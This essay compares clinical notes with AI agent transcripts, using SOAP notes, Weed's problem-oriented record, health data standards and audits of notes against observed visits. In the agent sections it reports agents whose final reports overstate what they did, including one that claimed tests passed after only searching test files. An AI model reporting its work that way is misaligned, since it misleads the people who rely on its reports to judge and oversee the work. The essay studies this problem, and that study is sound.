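# What clinical record-keeping teaches about separating observation from inference in AI agent transcripts

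## What do a clinical note and an agent transcript record?

Doctors, nurses and other health workers keep clinical notes on a patient's condition and on their own work. An AI agent's transcript is a comparable record. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a program that runs commands or searches a database, and reading the results. The transcript records one full run. Both notes and transcripts mix observations, which record what a patient reported or what an instrument or tool returned, with inferences, which go beyond those observations. A reader who was not there has to tell them apart, often using only the record.

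### The clinical note

*Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, says the note was originally meant to track the patient's condition and to tell the rest of the care team what the clinician who wrote it did and thought. Notes later gained other readers. Students learn from them, insurers pay doctors based on them, and patients increasingly read their own. Courts also use them, and trust an unaltered record from the time of the events more than the doctor's or patient's memory.

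The Medical Defence Union (MDU) helps British doctors answer complaints and legal claims. According to its *Effective record keeping*, a note helps its author remember what happened, informs colleagues who see the patient later, and provides evidence if anyone questions the author's care. *Good Medical Practice* (2024), which sets out the General Medical Council's standards for UK doctors, reflects that last use. It requires records to be clear, accurate, legible and contemporaneous, meaning written during the events or as soon as possible afterwards. Records should usually include the relevant clinical findings, the decisions, and who made the record and when. In all professional communication, doctors "must not present opinion as established fact".

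In medicine, a finding is an observation about a patient. Symptoms are findings that the patient feels and reports, such as pain or feeling feverish. Signs are findings that an examiner can see, hear, feel or measure, such as a rash or a temperature of 39°C. Test results from a laboratory or an instrument are also findings.

A diagnosis names the condition that the doctor believes explains the findings. Doctors often cannot settle on one straight away, so they write a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. *Medical records*, advice from Medical Protection, another organisation that defends doctors, lists examination findings and the differential diagnosis as separate entries. The widely used SOAP note keeps them in separate parts. Medical Protection also advises doctors to record negative findings, so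 a doctor who listened for a heart murmur and heard none should write that down.

### The agent transcript

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out any action the text specifies. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

1. The user gives an instruction. The surrounding software, which developers call a harness or scaffold, adds standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
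2. The model writes some reasoning text and then a tool call, which names a tool and the details of the request.
3. The software runs the tool, turns the output into text and adds that text to the conversation as the tool result.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and either calls another tool or stops.
5. When it stops, it writes a closing message to the user. This is the final report.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The stored record contains, in order, a reasoning item, a call to a command that prints the file, and the text of the file. The call and its output share an identifier, so a reader can match them. The turn ends with a message in which the model reports that it has added the diagram.

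The parts of a transcript therefore have different authors.

| Part of the transcript | What it holds | Who composes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and the standing rules | The user and the software's developers |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes before it acts or answers | The agent |
| Tool call | The command or request | The agent |
| Tool result | What came back | The tool and the code that formats its output |
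| Final report | The agent's account of what it did and achieved | The agent |

The tool-call log consists of the calls and the results, which the surrounding software saves as they occur.

Reasoning text in a transcript is often less complete than it appears. In Bolin's example, the readable part is a summary, stored beside an encrypted version that the user cannot read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions from real developers and found separate reasoning entries in only 670 of them. Those entries had a median length of 40 characters, which also suggests that they are summaries. Long runs can lose more information. When a conversation grew too long, an early version of Codex let the user ask the model for a summary, and the agent then continued from its own summary of earlier results.

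### A test for observation and inference

In either kind of record, a statement is usually an inference if it could be false even though the source returned exactly what the record contains. Otherwise, it is usually an observation.

In an invented example, a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. The doctor listens to his chest and writes "crackles at both lung bases", which are short popping sounds over the lowest part of each lung. Below that she writes "heart failure", a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can back up into the lungs.

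If she heard exactly those sounds, the first statement is true, but the second may still be wrong about which organ is at fault, because other conditions, such as scarring of the lungs, also produce crackles on both sides. In *“Velcro-type” crackles predict specific radiologic features of fibrotic interstitial lung disease* (2018), 81.1% of the people with a distinctive tearing kind of crackle on both sides had a pattern of scarring on a later scan. Those people were having detailed lung scans, so the figure does not apply to breathless patients in general.

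More findings strengthen an inference without turning it into an observation. *Does This Dyspneic Patient in the Emergency Department Have Congestive Heart Failure?* (Wang, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2005) opens with a 70-year-old woman who has crackles at both lung bases, earlier heart failure, raised pressure in the neck veins, an extra heart sound, swollen legs and an enlarged heart on the X-ray. Few doctors would hesitate to diagnose heart failure, but all of these findings could be accurate and her breathlessness that day could still have another cause, such as a chest infection.

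The wording of a statement can determine whether it is an observation or an inference. "He reports that the breathlessness is worse when he lies flat" is an observation because it records only what the patient said. Without "he reports that," the sentence is a claim about his body, and he might be mistaken.

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that orders with a discount code show the wrong tax, and asks it to fix the bug. The agent reads the code, edits one function and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. The tool result is "48 passed, 0 failed". The agent writes in its final report, "The tests passed. The bug is fixed."

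If the tool returned that line, "the tests passed" is true of that run, but "the bug is fixed" could still be false. Perhaps none of the 48 tests tries an order with a discount code, or the agent corrected the tax on the receipt but not the amount charged. "Crackles at both lung bases" and "heart failure" are related in the same way. The first statement in each pair reports what the test run or examination found, while the second infers a cause or state of affairs beyond those findings. A reader needs further reasons to accept that inference, such as knowing what the tests cover.

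Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, similarly distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The agent could look up the reservation with another tool call and so record the result in the transcript as an observation, though for many bugs no single call would be enough to observe the outcome.

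The same statement can be an observation or an inference, depending on what else the record contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich class "all tests pass" with "the bug is fixed" as claims about outcomes, which a list of actions can rarely confirm directly. The claim about the tests becomes an observation if the record includes the output of a test run. Otherwise it is an inference at best, and in one session they checked by hand, the agent had only searched through the test files. If the agent edits the code again after a test run, "the tests passed" is still an observation about the earlier version, but "the tests pass" is now an inference about the current one.

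### A difference of degree and of source

Real records are harder to sort than the test suggests, because hearing a crackle already takes judgement. In *Listening panel agreement and characteristics of lung sounds digitally recorded from children* (2017), trained experts classified recordings of young children's lungs. For the 709 sick children, the experts' agreement on whether any crackle was present was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two possible answers, a score of 0.41 on this measure means they gave the same verdict on about 70% of the recordings. When experts heard a recording a second time, agreement with their own first verdict was higher, at 0.62 to 0.68.

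*The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles* (Aviles-Solis, Storvoll and colleagues, 2020) calls the interpretation of lung sounds "a subjective task" on which listeners disagree. The study asked 23 medical students to classify 30 recordings, half of them normal, to test whether seeing a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, improved agreement. But the amount of judgement varies with the sound. In the study of lung scarring, chest physicians' agreement reached 0.69 on whether the tearing crackles were present on both sides. That study calculated agreement by a different formula, so the comparison with 0.41 is rough, but listeners do seem to disagree less about a distinctive sound.

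Strictly speaking, "crackles at both lung bases" is the doctor's classification of a sound. Another competent doctor might have described the same sound differently.

Tool results have an equivalent weakness. The agent sees a tool's internal result only after code called a formatter has turned it into text, and that text can mislead. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes an archive search that printed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. An agent that copied this line would have recorded the tool's output accurately, but a reader would still get the wrong number.

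Every statement in a clinical note or an agent transcript involves some interpretation, but some involve more than others. "Crackles" describes a sound with little interpretation. "Fluid in the lungs" adds a claim about what caused the sound, and "heart failure" adds another about what caused the fluid, so a doctor who writes it has more ways of being wrong. Statements also differ in their source, which is often easier to check than how much interpretation they contain. A second doctor can listen to the same chest if it hasn't changed, and a developer can rerun the same tests on the same code. "Heart failure" and "the bug is fixed" are conclusions, so a colleague who doubts them has to reason again from the findings. Because observations can be repeated, they are more useful when the author records how they were made. For example, "48 passed" is of little use to a developer without the command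 that produced it, since the command may have run only some of the tests.

### The log and the narrated account

Doctors and agents both write the accounts by which other people judge their work. The reader of a clinical note was usually absent from the examination. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the same arrangement in software, where a developer hands over a task, steps away and comes back to a message about edited files and a fixed bug. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis, or an agent that has just produced a plausible repair, may without any dishonesty write down the conclusion as though someone had observed it.

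The main difference between a clinical note and an agent transcript is what other evidence survives. A physical examination usually leaves no record except the note. Hospitals do not routinely record what a doctor hears through a stethoscope, so if a doctor writes "lungs clear" without having listened, a later reader has no other record to check it against. Laboratory results, scans and heart tracings are partial exceptions, because a machine produces them and the hospital can keep the originals. The reader learns what the patient described and what the doctor heard or felt only from the doctor's account.

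An agent also narrates its work in its stated plans, its reasoning text and its final report. Separately, the surrounding software records each call in a log that, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich put it, "the agent does not compose". Their study depends on being able to compare the narration with the log.

The log is not fully independent of the agent. The agent chooses which commands to run, so it decides what there is to record. It also writes the commands, and a command may only print a sentence the agent put in it. A line such as "all checks complete" in a tool result may therefore be the agent's own words, and a reader can tell only by reading the call as well as the result.

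A gap also means different things in the two kinds of record. If a complete log contains no test run, the agent ran no tests through its tools. But if a note doesn't mention the lungs, the doctor may not have listened to them, or may have heard nothing unusual and left that out.

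## How do medical records separate findings from conclusions?

Doctors around the world learn to separate findings from conclusions by writing notes in the problem-oriented medical record, a format from the 1960s that includes the SOAP note. Its inventor, Lawrence Weed, was an American doctor who had spent years as a biochemist and wanted medical records to be as dependable as laboratory notebooks. *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (Weed, 1968) called for a more organised record, more use of staff who were not doctors, and a more positive attitude to computers.

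### Weed's problem-oriented record

Weed objected to charts that grouped entries by source, with laboratory results, X-rays and doctors' notes kept in separate places. In a 1971 lecture, printed in HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022), he went through a chart he had picked from the host hospital's clinic that morning. The first full assessment listed two problems, a stroke and severe anxiety. Further on he found hip X-rays, a urinary infection, lung disease and a long run of blood tests that neither problem explained. He estimated that the woman had at least ten problems, and he could not judge her care without knowing what they were.

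His alternative has four parts:

1. The data base, which holds the patient's history, the physical examination and basic laboratory results. The clinic decides in advance what every patient's data base must contain.
2. The problem list, a numbered page at the front of the chart. A problem is anything that needs treatment or further investigation, including social difficulties.
3. A plan for each problem, covering what else to find out, how to treat it and what to tell the patient.
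4. Progress notes, each with the number and title of the problem it concerns.

Weed wanted doctors to complete the data base before they tried to explain it. He complained that they "played Sherlock Holmes too early", choosing each question based on the last answer and collecting less and less data as their confidence grew. In his own clinics, staff who were not doctors gave patients a 32-question form and took measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, in nine to eleven minutes. By his account, this showed doctors had been missing an average of 5.2 problems per patient. He did not explain in the lecture how his team had counted them, so the number is weak evidence, though it illustrates his concern about missed problems.

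In *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care*, a 1977 reassessment of the format for family doctors, Froom doubted that more data was always better. One group's form was 17 pages long for each hospital patient, and Froom asked whether the extra pages would make the important facts harder to find.

### The four parts of a SOAP note

Each progress note in Weed's system deals with one problem. Weed told doctors to give the patient's point of view first, then the objective data, then their own interpretation and next step. These became the subjective, objective, assessment and plan parts of the SOAP note. A note for the invented 68-year-old man who came to the emergency department with breathlessness might read as follows.

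| Part | Problem 1: breathlessness |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Breathless for two days. Reports that it is worse when he lies flat and that he slept in a chair last night. Says he has no chest pain. |
| Objective | Temperature 36.8°C. 26 breaths a minute. Crackles at both lung bases. Both ankles swollen. |
| Assessment | Heart failure most likely, given the crackles, the swollen ankles and the trouble lying flat. Chest infection less likely without a fever. Scarring of the lungs could also explain the crackles. |
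| Plan | Chest X-ray, heart tracing and blood tests today. Start a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. Tell him what the doctors suspect and what the tests are for. |

Froom assigned symptoms, reactions to treatment and new developments to the subjective part, and physical, laboratory and X-ray findings to the objective part. Both parts therefore hold observations, which come from the patient in the subjective part and from an examiner or an instrument in the objective part. Calling an observation "subjective" here does not make it doubtful, because the man knows better than anyone how breathless he feels, whereas even trained listeners can disagree about crackles.

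Patients also report diagnoses. If the man says another doctor once told him he had asthma, the note can record that in the subjective part as something he said, and a colleague can look for the tests that led to the diagnosis.

Inference belongs in the assessment. *Problem-Oriented Medical Record (POMR)*, a guide from Loyola University Chicago's Stritch School of Medicine, requires doctors who have not settled on a diagnosis to list the possibilities in order of priority and give a brief reason for each. The reasons make the inference easier to check. If a doctor ranked infection lower because the patient had no fever, a colleague who reads the note can take the patient's temperature again. The guide also forbids an assessment that only repeats the title of the problem. If the problem is already listed as "congestive heart failure", the doctor has to add whether it is better or worse, or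 what is causing it.

The plan then shows how the doctor will test the possibilities. The school's example is a 23-year-old woman whose chest hurts when she breathes. Her doctor suspects a clot in the lung, inflammation of the sac around the heart, or a viral inflammation of the lining of the lungs. A lung scan comes first, and a positive result means a clot. If the scan is negative, she has an ultrasound of the heart, where fluid around the heart suggests the sac is inflamed. If the ultrasound is also negative, the doctor diagnoses the viral inflammation "by exclusion". The plan includes no test for a virus, so this diagnosis depends on the doctor having listed all the plausible alternatives.

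Medical students have to learn where each kind of statement goes in a note. *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* reproduces feedback on notes from surgical training. One student wrote "appears well-perfused" under the physical examination, meaning that enough blood seemed to be reaching the tissues. The reviewer asked for the finding itself, such as a pulse felt in both feet. Another student put a diagnosis where the patient's own complaint should go.

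Findings also appear in the assessment. KevinMD's *A return to the problem-oriented SOAP note* (2018) includes an invented 1975-style note about a patient with dangerously high blood sugar. The note's assessment names a complication of diabetes, which is an inference, but also includes the laboratory findings that the patient's potassium and phosphate remain normal. This does little harm, because a doctor can recognise a laboratory result anywhere in a note. Putting an interpretation among the findings is worse, because readers may assume that someone observed it.

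### How precisely to state a problem

An entry on the problem list is a short title with no room for reasons, so Weed required "a precise, reproducible statement of the problem", at a level the author could understand and guarantee. He allowed no question marks, no "probable" and no "rule out", the phrase doctors use for a disease they want to test for and exclude.

In the lecture, Weed acted out how to state a problem at the right level. A doctor cannot tell whether a patient has rheumatic heart disease or a disease of the heart muscle, so Weed asks what the doctor does know. If the doctor is sure of heart failure, the problem is "heart failure". If not, the problem is the patient's shortness of breath, which anyone who enters the room can confirm. In another case, a new intern had written "organic heart disease" with a question mark, and could recall only that the patient had a funny-looking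 heart tracing. Weed told him to write that down if it was all he understood. A colleague would then ask what was funny about it, look at the tracing and see U waves, which are small extra waves after each heartbeat. A specialist can start to deal with "U waves in cardiogram" over the telephone.

Weed also gave an example of how listing a suspicion as a problem can do harm. A chart at his own hospital had "rule out diabetes" as problem five, with no record of the finding that prompted it, and the doctor could no longer remember what it was. If the patient's blood sugar test comes back normal, a colleague may cross off the problem and send her home, although she still has whatever finding raised the suspicion, such as vaginal inflammation or nerve damage.

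Froom gave family doctors the same rule. A patient with abdominal pain may well have an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, but the list should read "abdominal pain" until someone has seen the ulcer with an endoscope. The doctor then marks the pain as resolved and adds "duodenal ulcer". Suspected diagnoses go elsewhere in the chart. Weed moved them to the plan, next to the test that would settle each one. Stritch puts them in the assessment and the tests in the plan.

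Stritch School of Medicine's version of the rule is to define each problem "at its highest level of defensibility". In its example, a student on a first hospital placement sees a patient who is vomiting and confused, and finds twitching muscles and a friction rub, a scratching sound from the inflamed sac around the heart. Blood tests show high potassium and high urea, a waste product. The student enters these findings as six separate problems. A more experienced doctor would recognise all six as effects of uremia, a buildup in the blood of waste that the kidneys should remove, and would enter only uremia. Over the following days, the student revises the list to match.

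| Problem | 2 May | 3 May | 7 May, after a kidney biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood urea | Uremia | Uremia caused by membranous disease of the kidney's filters |
| 2 to 6 | High potassium, muscle twitching, friction rub, vomiting, confusion | See problem 1 | |

The school accepts both the student's list and the experienced doctor's. The problem list can include inferences, such as uremia, as well as observations. The author can add an inference once they can defend it, and how soon they can do that depends on what they know.

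The school's guide does not always follow its own rule. It describes an elderly, lonely woman with a broken hip who answers yes to every question about symptoms. It says her doctor may list either "positive review of systems", the term for such answers, or "depression", because the answers *may* be signs of it. By Weed's standard, "depression" is a suspicion and belongs in the plan.

Doctors can also err by stating problems too cautiously. In *Problems with medical records*, Dunea recalls a seminar that Weed led in Atlanta in 1972. Visitors to the local teaching hospital the next day found patients with as many as twenty problems listed in their records. A simple urinary infection was entered as five problems: white cells in the urine, bacteria in the urine, frequent urination, pain on urinating, and fever. Each entry was defensible, but together they hid a diagnosis that any of the doctors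 could have made.

Weed had already answered this complaint in 1968. He held that a doctor who analysed each finding completely would automatically connect the related ones, and that failing to connect them showed a gap in the doctor's understanding. Society of Hospital Medicine's *Putting the “A” Back in SOAP Notes* (2012), a post by a doctor at a San Francisco teaching hospital, blames the software as well. The hospital's new electronic record made doctors write about each problem separately, then combined the entries into a note. After working on the wards, the doctor often could not tell from the notes whether a patient was getting better or worse, and proposed a compulsory field for the overall picture. This is one doctor's experience of a three-month-old system, but it suggests that a form can separate statements so thoroughly that nobody writes down how they fit together.

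Medicine never settled on one version of the rule for separating findings from conclusions. *Determinants of a successful problem list* reports that opinions differ on what belongs on the list, and quotes a definition that covers only current and past diagnoses. Taken literally, that definition would exclude "abdominal pain" because it is a symptom.

### Missing examinations and later corrections

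Weed's data base includes what the clinician checked for and did not find, so readers have fewer gaps to interpret. *Enhancing mental health care*, which adapts his system for psychiatry, gives the example of a clinician who asks about hallucinations and writes down that the patient has none.

Stritch School of Medicine requires doctors to record examinations they skipped. In its example, a woman arrives bleeding from the upper gut and is too unstable for a pelvic examination and a cervical smear. She has had neither for two years. The doctor adds a problem called "Incomplete Data Base" and writes "Pelvic/Paps Not Done". A week later, once she has had both, the doctor draws an arrow and writes "Done-Normal". The entry reminds the team to do the examination and prevents anyone from mistaking the gap for a normal result in the meantime. Weed later argued for the same practice in diagnosis generally,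 saying that doctors should record as unknown any finding they had no time to check.

The arrows on the school's lists also preserve earlier wording. On 3 May the student leaves "high blood urea" in place, draws an arrow from it to "uremia", and adds the date, which sends the reader to that day's progress note for the reasons. Similarly, doctors who correct a paper note usually put a single line through the mistake so that it stays legible, write the correction, and add the date and their signature. Electronic systems can preserve the original by keeping earlier versions. A later reader needs the old wording to understand what people did at the time. For example, a nurse who gave a drug for high potassium on 2 May was acting on the list as it stood that day.

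Old entries can mislead when nobody corrects them. *Remembering the Classics*, by Schwartz and Schreiner, gives an example from Schreiner's own record. For years the first item on his problem list was "history of thyroid cancer". Surgeons had removed a benign lump from his thyroid in 2003, and the laboratory also found tiny cancers that never needed treatment. The entry suggested a more serious illness than the laboratory had found, and doctor after doctor began the visit by asking about the cancer.

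### Findings and impression in radiology

Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and scans, usually write their reports under two headings. "Findings" describes what is visible in the images, and "impression" gives the radiologist's interpretation. For the breathless man, the findings might be "enlarged heart, hazy shadowing at both lung bases, no rib fracture", and the impression might be "probable heart failure, infection not excluded".

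Weed thought "impression" was a terrible word to use in a problem list, because a reader would need the author's help to know what it was based on. A radiologist's impression avoids much of that difficulty because the findings are on the same page and the hospital keeps the images, so another radiologist can look at them again. But a hurried doctor may read only the impression, so any doubt has to appear there too.

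### Observations and conclusions in data standards

Designers of electronic records have built the distinction into their data formats. openEHR, an open specification for health records, has separate entry types called Observation and Evaluation. An Observation holds what someone measured, saw or heard from the patient, and has fields for the method and the patient's state at the time. For example, a blood pressure entry can include the cuff size and whether the patient was sitting down. An Evaluation holds an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or a risk estimate.

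FHIR is a standard, published by HL7, that hospitals, laboratories and apps use to exchange health data. It has an Observation resource for measurements and simple statements about a patient, and a Condition resource for diagnoses and other problems. The separation is incomplete, because an Observation can also include an interpretation such as "high". If an Observation has no value, the sender can give a coded reason, such as "not performed".

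A Condition can carry a verification status. FHIR Release 5 permits six values.

| Verification status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | There is not enough evidence to treat the condition as confirmed |
| Provisional | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration |
| Differential | One of several competing diagnoses |
| Confirmed | There is enough evidence to treat the condition as confirmed |
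| Refuted | Later evidence has ruled the condition out |
| Entered in error | The entry was a mistake and is not valid |

HL7 treats "provisional" and "differential" as more specific kinds of "unconfirmed". Unlike Weed, who banned suspicions from the problem list, FHIR allows them with a label. This works only if the label stays with them, but the field is optional, and a program could show the name of a disease without its status. The last two values cover different kinds of correction. A doctor who suspected a clot and then saw a clear scan would mark the diagnosis "refuted", whereas one who had typed it into the wrong patient's record would mark it "entered in error".

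### Billing codes for uncertain diagnoses

American hospitals and clinics code diagnoses for billing and statistics using a classification called ICD-10-CM. The official guidelines treat uncertain diagnoses differently depending on where the patient is treated. In an outpatient clinic, coders must not code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable", "suspected" or "likely". They code whatever is most certain about that visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. This practice is close to Froom's rule for the problem list.

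For hospital inpatients, by contrast, coders record a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as though the doctor had established it. They may therefore code "probable pneumonia" as cough and fever for a clinic patient but as pneumonia for an inpatient. The guidelines' reason is that the tests and early treatment for a suspected disease are much like those for an established one. The exceptions are a few infections, including HIV and COVID-19, which coders may record only when the doctor has confirmed them.

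That reasoning makes sense for billing, because the hospital did the work either way. But the word "probable" appears only in the doctor's note, so a researcher who counts pneumonia cases from the codes cannot tell which ones a doctor was sure of. Payment for a hospital stay also often depends on the coded diagnosis, which gives hospitals a reason to code a named disease rather than a list of symptoms.

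### What the format leaves to judgement

The problem-oriented record spread quickly. Froom cites a 1972 survey in which 82% of medical schools taught it, while *Problem-oriented documentation* puts the share of American schools at 73% in 1973. But Froom knew of only two studies that compared it with traditional records, and neither found it superior.

Stephen Goldfinger, who called himself a believer in the system, published a critique of it in 1973, and Schwartz and Schreiner reprint its main points. Goldfinger described the record as a way to organise and display data, thoughts and actions, which does not by itself improve care. A doctor can put a careless examination under "objective" and a poor guess under "assessment", and the note will look the same as a good one. He also thought the system put too little emphasis on the accuracy of the data.

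Goldfinger worried that an arrow from a problem to a diagnosis doesn't show how much the doctor relied on data and how much on intuition. On the student's list, one arrow leads from high blood urea to uremia and another from uremia to a specific kidney disease. The first diagnosis came from recognising a pattern and the second from a biopsy, yet the arrows look identical. Goldfinger suggested writing "C.J.", for clinical judgement, beside every arrow. This would remind readers that someone had made a decision, but they would still have to read the progress note to judge how good it was.

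Three of Weed's supporters, Hurst, Walker and Hall, replied in the same journal. They agreed that doctors could use the record badly, but they wanted reviewers to be able to tell whether a vague problem came from unreliable data or from faulty analysis. Keeping findings and conclusions apart lets a reviewer check whether the conclusion follows from the findings, but not whether the findings are true. Weed's answer, as Dunea remembers it from the 1972 seminar, was to have other people repeat the examination. If an intern found an enlarged spleen, the senior doctors would each feel the patient's abdomen before the finding went into the record.

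Few hospitals adopted the whole system. Weed had wanted a section, ideally with a diagram, that explained how a patient's findings were related, but according to Dunea this was the first part to disappear. In time only the SOAP notes survived. Weed's group built a computerised version of the system, PROMIS, but Takeda reports in *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?* that it was not widely accepted and that some doctors found it too authoritarian.

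The result disappointed Weed. In *Medicine in Denial* (2011), he and Lincoln Weed wrote that the system's disciplines were "alien to the culture of medicine", which they thought preferred doctors' personal judgement and habits. Leslie Kernisan, a specialist in the care of older people, responded to the book in The Health Care Blog's *The Problem-Oriented Medical Record* (2013). She agrees with this explanation but thinks it is incomplete. Many of her elderly patients have 15 to 20 problems, and the length of visits and the way insurers pay for them prevent doctors from working through them all. InformationWeek's *Informatics Pioneer Says Healthcare Needs Better Systems* reports that Weed, in a talk at 89, complained that medicine still had no system.

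The book also recommends that the plan for each problem start with the problem's "basis", meaning the complaints and abnormalities that are evidence for it. A later item should list the hypotheses still to investigate and a way to test each one. A SOAP note has no separate place for either item, so the link between a conclusion and its evidence depends on what the doctor chooses to write in the assessment.

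## Do clinical notes keep findings and conclusions apart in practice?

Clinical notes often list findings that nobody seems to have observed. A doctor, a template or a computer program can put any sentence under a heading meant for observations, such as "objective", whether or not anyone observed what it describes. Researchers have measured how often this happens by watching or recording visits and comparing them with the notes. They have recently run similar checks on AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recording of the visit.

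### Notes compared with visits

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues sent observers to follow emergency residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, at two American teaching hospitals. The researchers told the residents that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and did not mention that anyone would check their notes. The final sample was 9 residents and 180 visits.

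Observers ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist, while audio recorders captured the doctor's questions. The researchers then compared these records with the note's review of systems and physical examination. The review of systems covers the symptoms in each part of the body and belongs with the subjective material, while the physical examination belongs in the objective part. The researchers counted an examination entry only if an observer could have checked it. For example, they counted "lungs clear to auscultation" because it implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored", because a doctor can judge that without doing anything visible.

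| Part of the note | Body systems documented | Confirmed by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Review of systems | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Review of systems, ignoring "all others negative" | 1,304 | 707 (54.2%) |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The second row results from a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote "all other systems negative" or an equivalent. The researchers took this to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 systems, but the recordings supported a median of five.

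Unconfirmed entries were much more common in parts of the examination that had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, observers could not confirm 22 of 26 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat, but only 4 of 38 examinations of the heart and lungs. The numbers are small, and nobody has validated this way of grouping the examinations. Still, the difference suggests that a colleague reading about the breathless man from the earlier example could rely more on the entry for his lungs than on the entry for his ears.

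An examination that the observers didn't confirm may still have happened. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who could have missed something that only a doctor would notice, and a doctor may have gone back to a patient alone. When two observers watched the same examination, their records agreed 96.8% of the time, so careless observation probably doesn't explain most of the gap. But all the doctors came from one training programme, and three of the original twelve withdrew after learning the study's real purpose, so although the study is good evidence that the problem exists, it is weak evidence of how common it is among doctors in general.

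Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, relied less on an observer's judgment. Actors trained to portray a particular case visited 36 doctors unannounced and secretly recorded the visits. The notes from 105 visits contained 181 false entries and 455 omissions, or roughly two false entries and four omissions per note. Weiner and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume the record reflects the care a doctor gave.

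Older research also found that omissions are more common in notes than invented entries. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a study that checked records against audio recordings for advice to stop smoking. The records mentioned the advice only 31% of the time when doctors had given it, and 1% of the time when they had not. Berdahl's team found far more unsupported entries, but they had chosen the two parts of the note where they expected stock text to cause problems. Doctors rarely have stock text about smoking advice that appears in every note.

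Notes can also report the problem itself inaccurately. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared 49 recorded visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the notes that followed. Notes accurately reflected the conversation in 31 visits for issues the patient raised and in 21 for issues the clinician raised. Some visits may not have had both kinds of issue, so the shares of accurate notes may be higher than these counts suggest. The study also found information in the wrong part of the note, although 45 of the 49 notes had an assessment and plan section.

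### How unobserved findings get into a note

Electronic records let doctors insert a complete normal examination with a click or a typed shortcut. The inserted text might read "lungs clear, abdomen soft, no swelling of the legs", and the doctor is supposed to delete whatever they did not check and correct whatever was abnormal. A doctor who skips the abdomen would write nothing about it on a blank page, but with a template they have to remember to delete "abdomen soft". If they forget, the note contains a negative finding that nobody made. Weed's followers taught the opposite practice of recording a skipped examination on the problem list as "not done".

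Payment rules gave American doctors a reason to keep the extra text. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to tie payment to what doctors documented, so a longer history and examination could justify a higher charge. Weiner and colleagues therefore compared what each visit would cost if billed from the note and if billed from the recording. They warned that entries for services nobody provided may inflate estimates of the care patients receive. Berdahl and colleagues recommended that insurers stop rewarding long notes.

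Berdahl's data don't directly support either explanation. The study could not separate the effects of templates, menus and copied text, and did not collect billing codes. Each doctor behaved much the same at both hospitals, which suggests habit rather than pressure from one employer. Human scribes, who write the note while the doctor works, made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one, although every visit with a scribe was at the same hospital.

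Copying brings in findings that someone did observe, but on an earlier day. Suppose a doctor writes "crackles at both lung bases" in the breathless man's note on Monday. On Wednesday a colleague copies the note and updates the plan but leaves the examination as it was. Unless the colleague listened again, Monday's observation has become an inference that the man's lungs have not changed, even though he has had two days of a drug meant to remove the fluid. The wording is the same either way, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone listened on Wednesday.

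*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured how much text doctors and other staff carry forward in this way. The study covered all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A word counted as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. A little over half of this came from the same author's earlier writing, and the rest from someone else's.

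The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection began in January 2015 and text copied from a 2014 note would have looked new. The method also misses text that an author paraphrased, and it counts templates that several authors share, so some of the duplicated text was never copied from another note.

Duplicated text can be accurate and useful. A penicillin allergy recorded last year is still true this year, and a doctor who copies it forward keeps it where colleagues will see it. Steinkamp and colleagues call copying a rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author. They argue that a ban would scatter useful information across hundreds of notes, and would prefer a shared document that staff edit in place, with earlier versions kept. They do worry that "viral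 copies of errata" spread until nobody can correct them all. Even one uncorrected entry can mislead one doctor after another, as Schreiner's "history of thyroid cancer" did.

### AI scribes

AI scribe software transcribes the recorded conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, often in SOAP form, for the clinician to correct and sign. Because the scribe works from the conversation, it can record a physical finding only if someone said it aloud.

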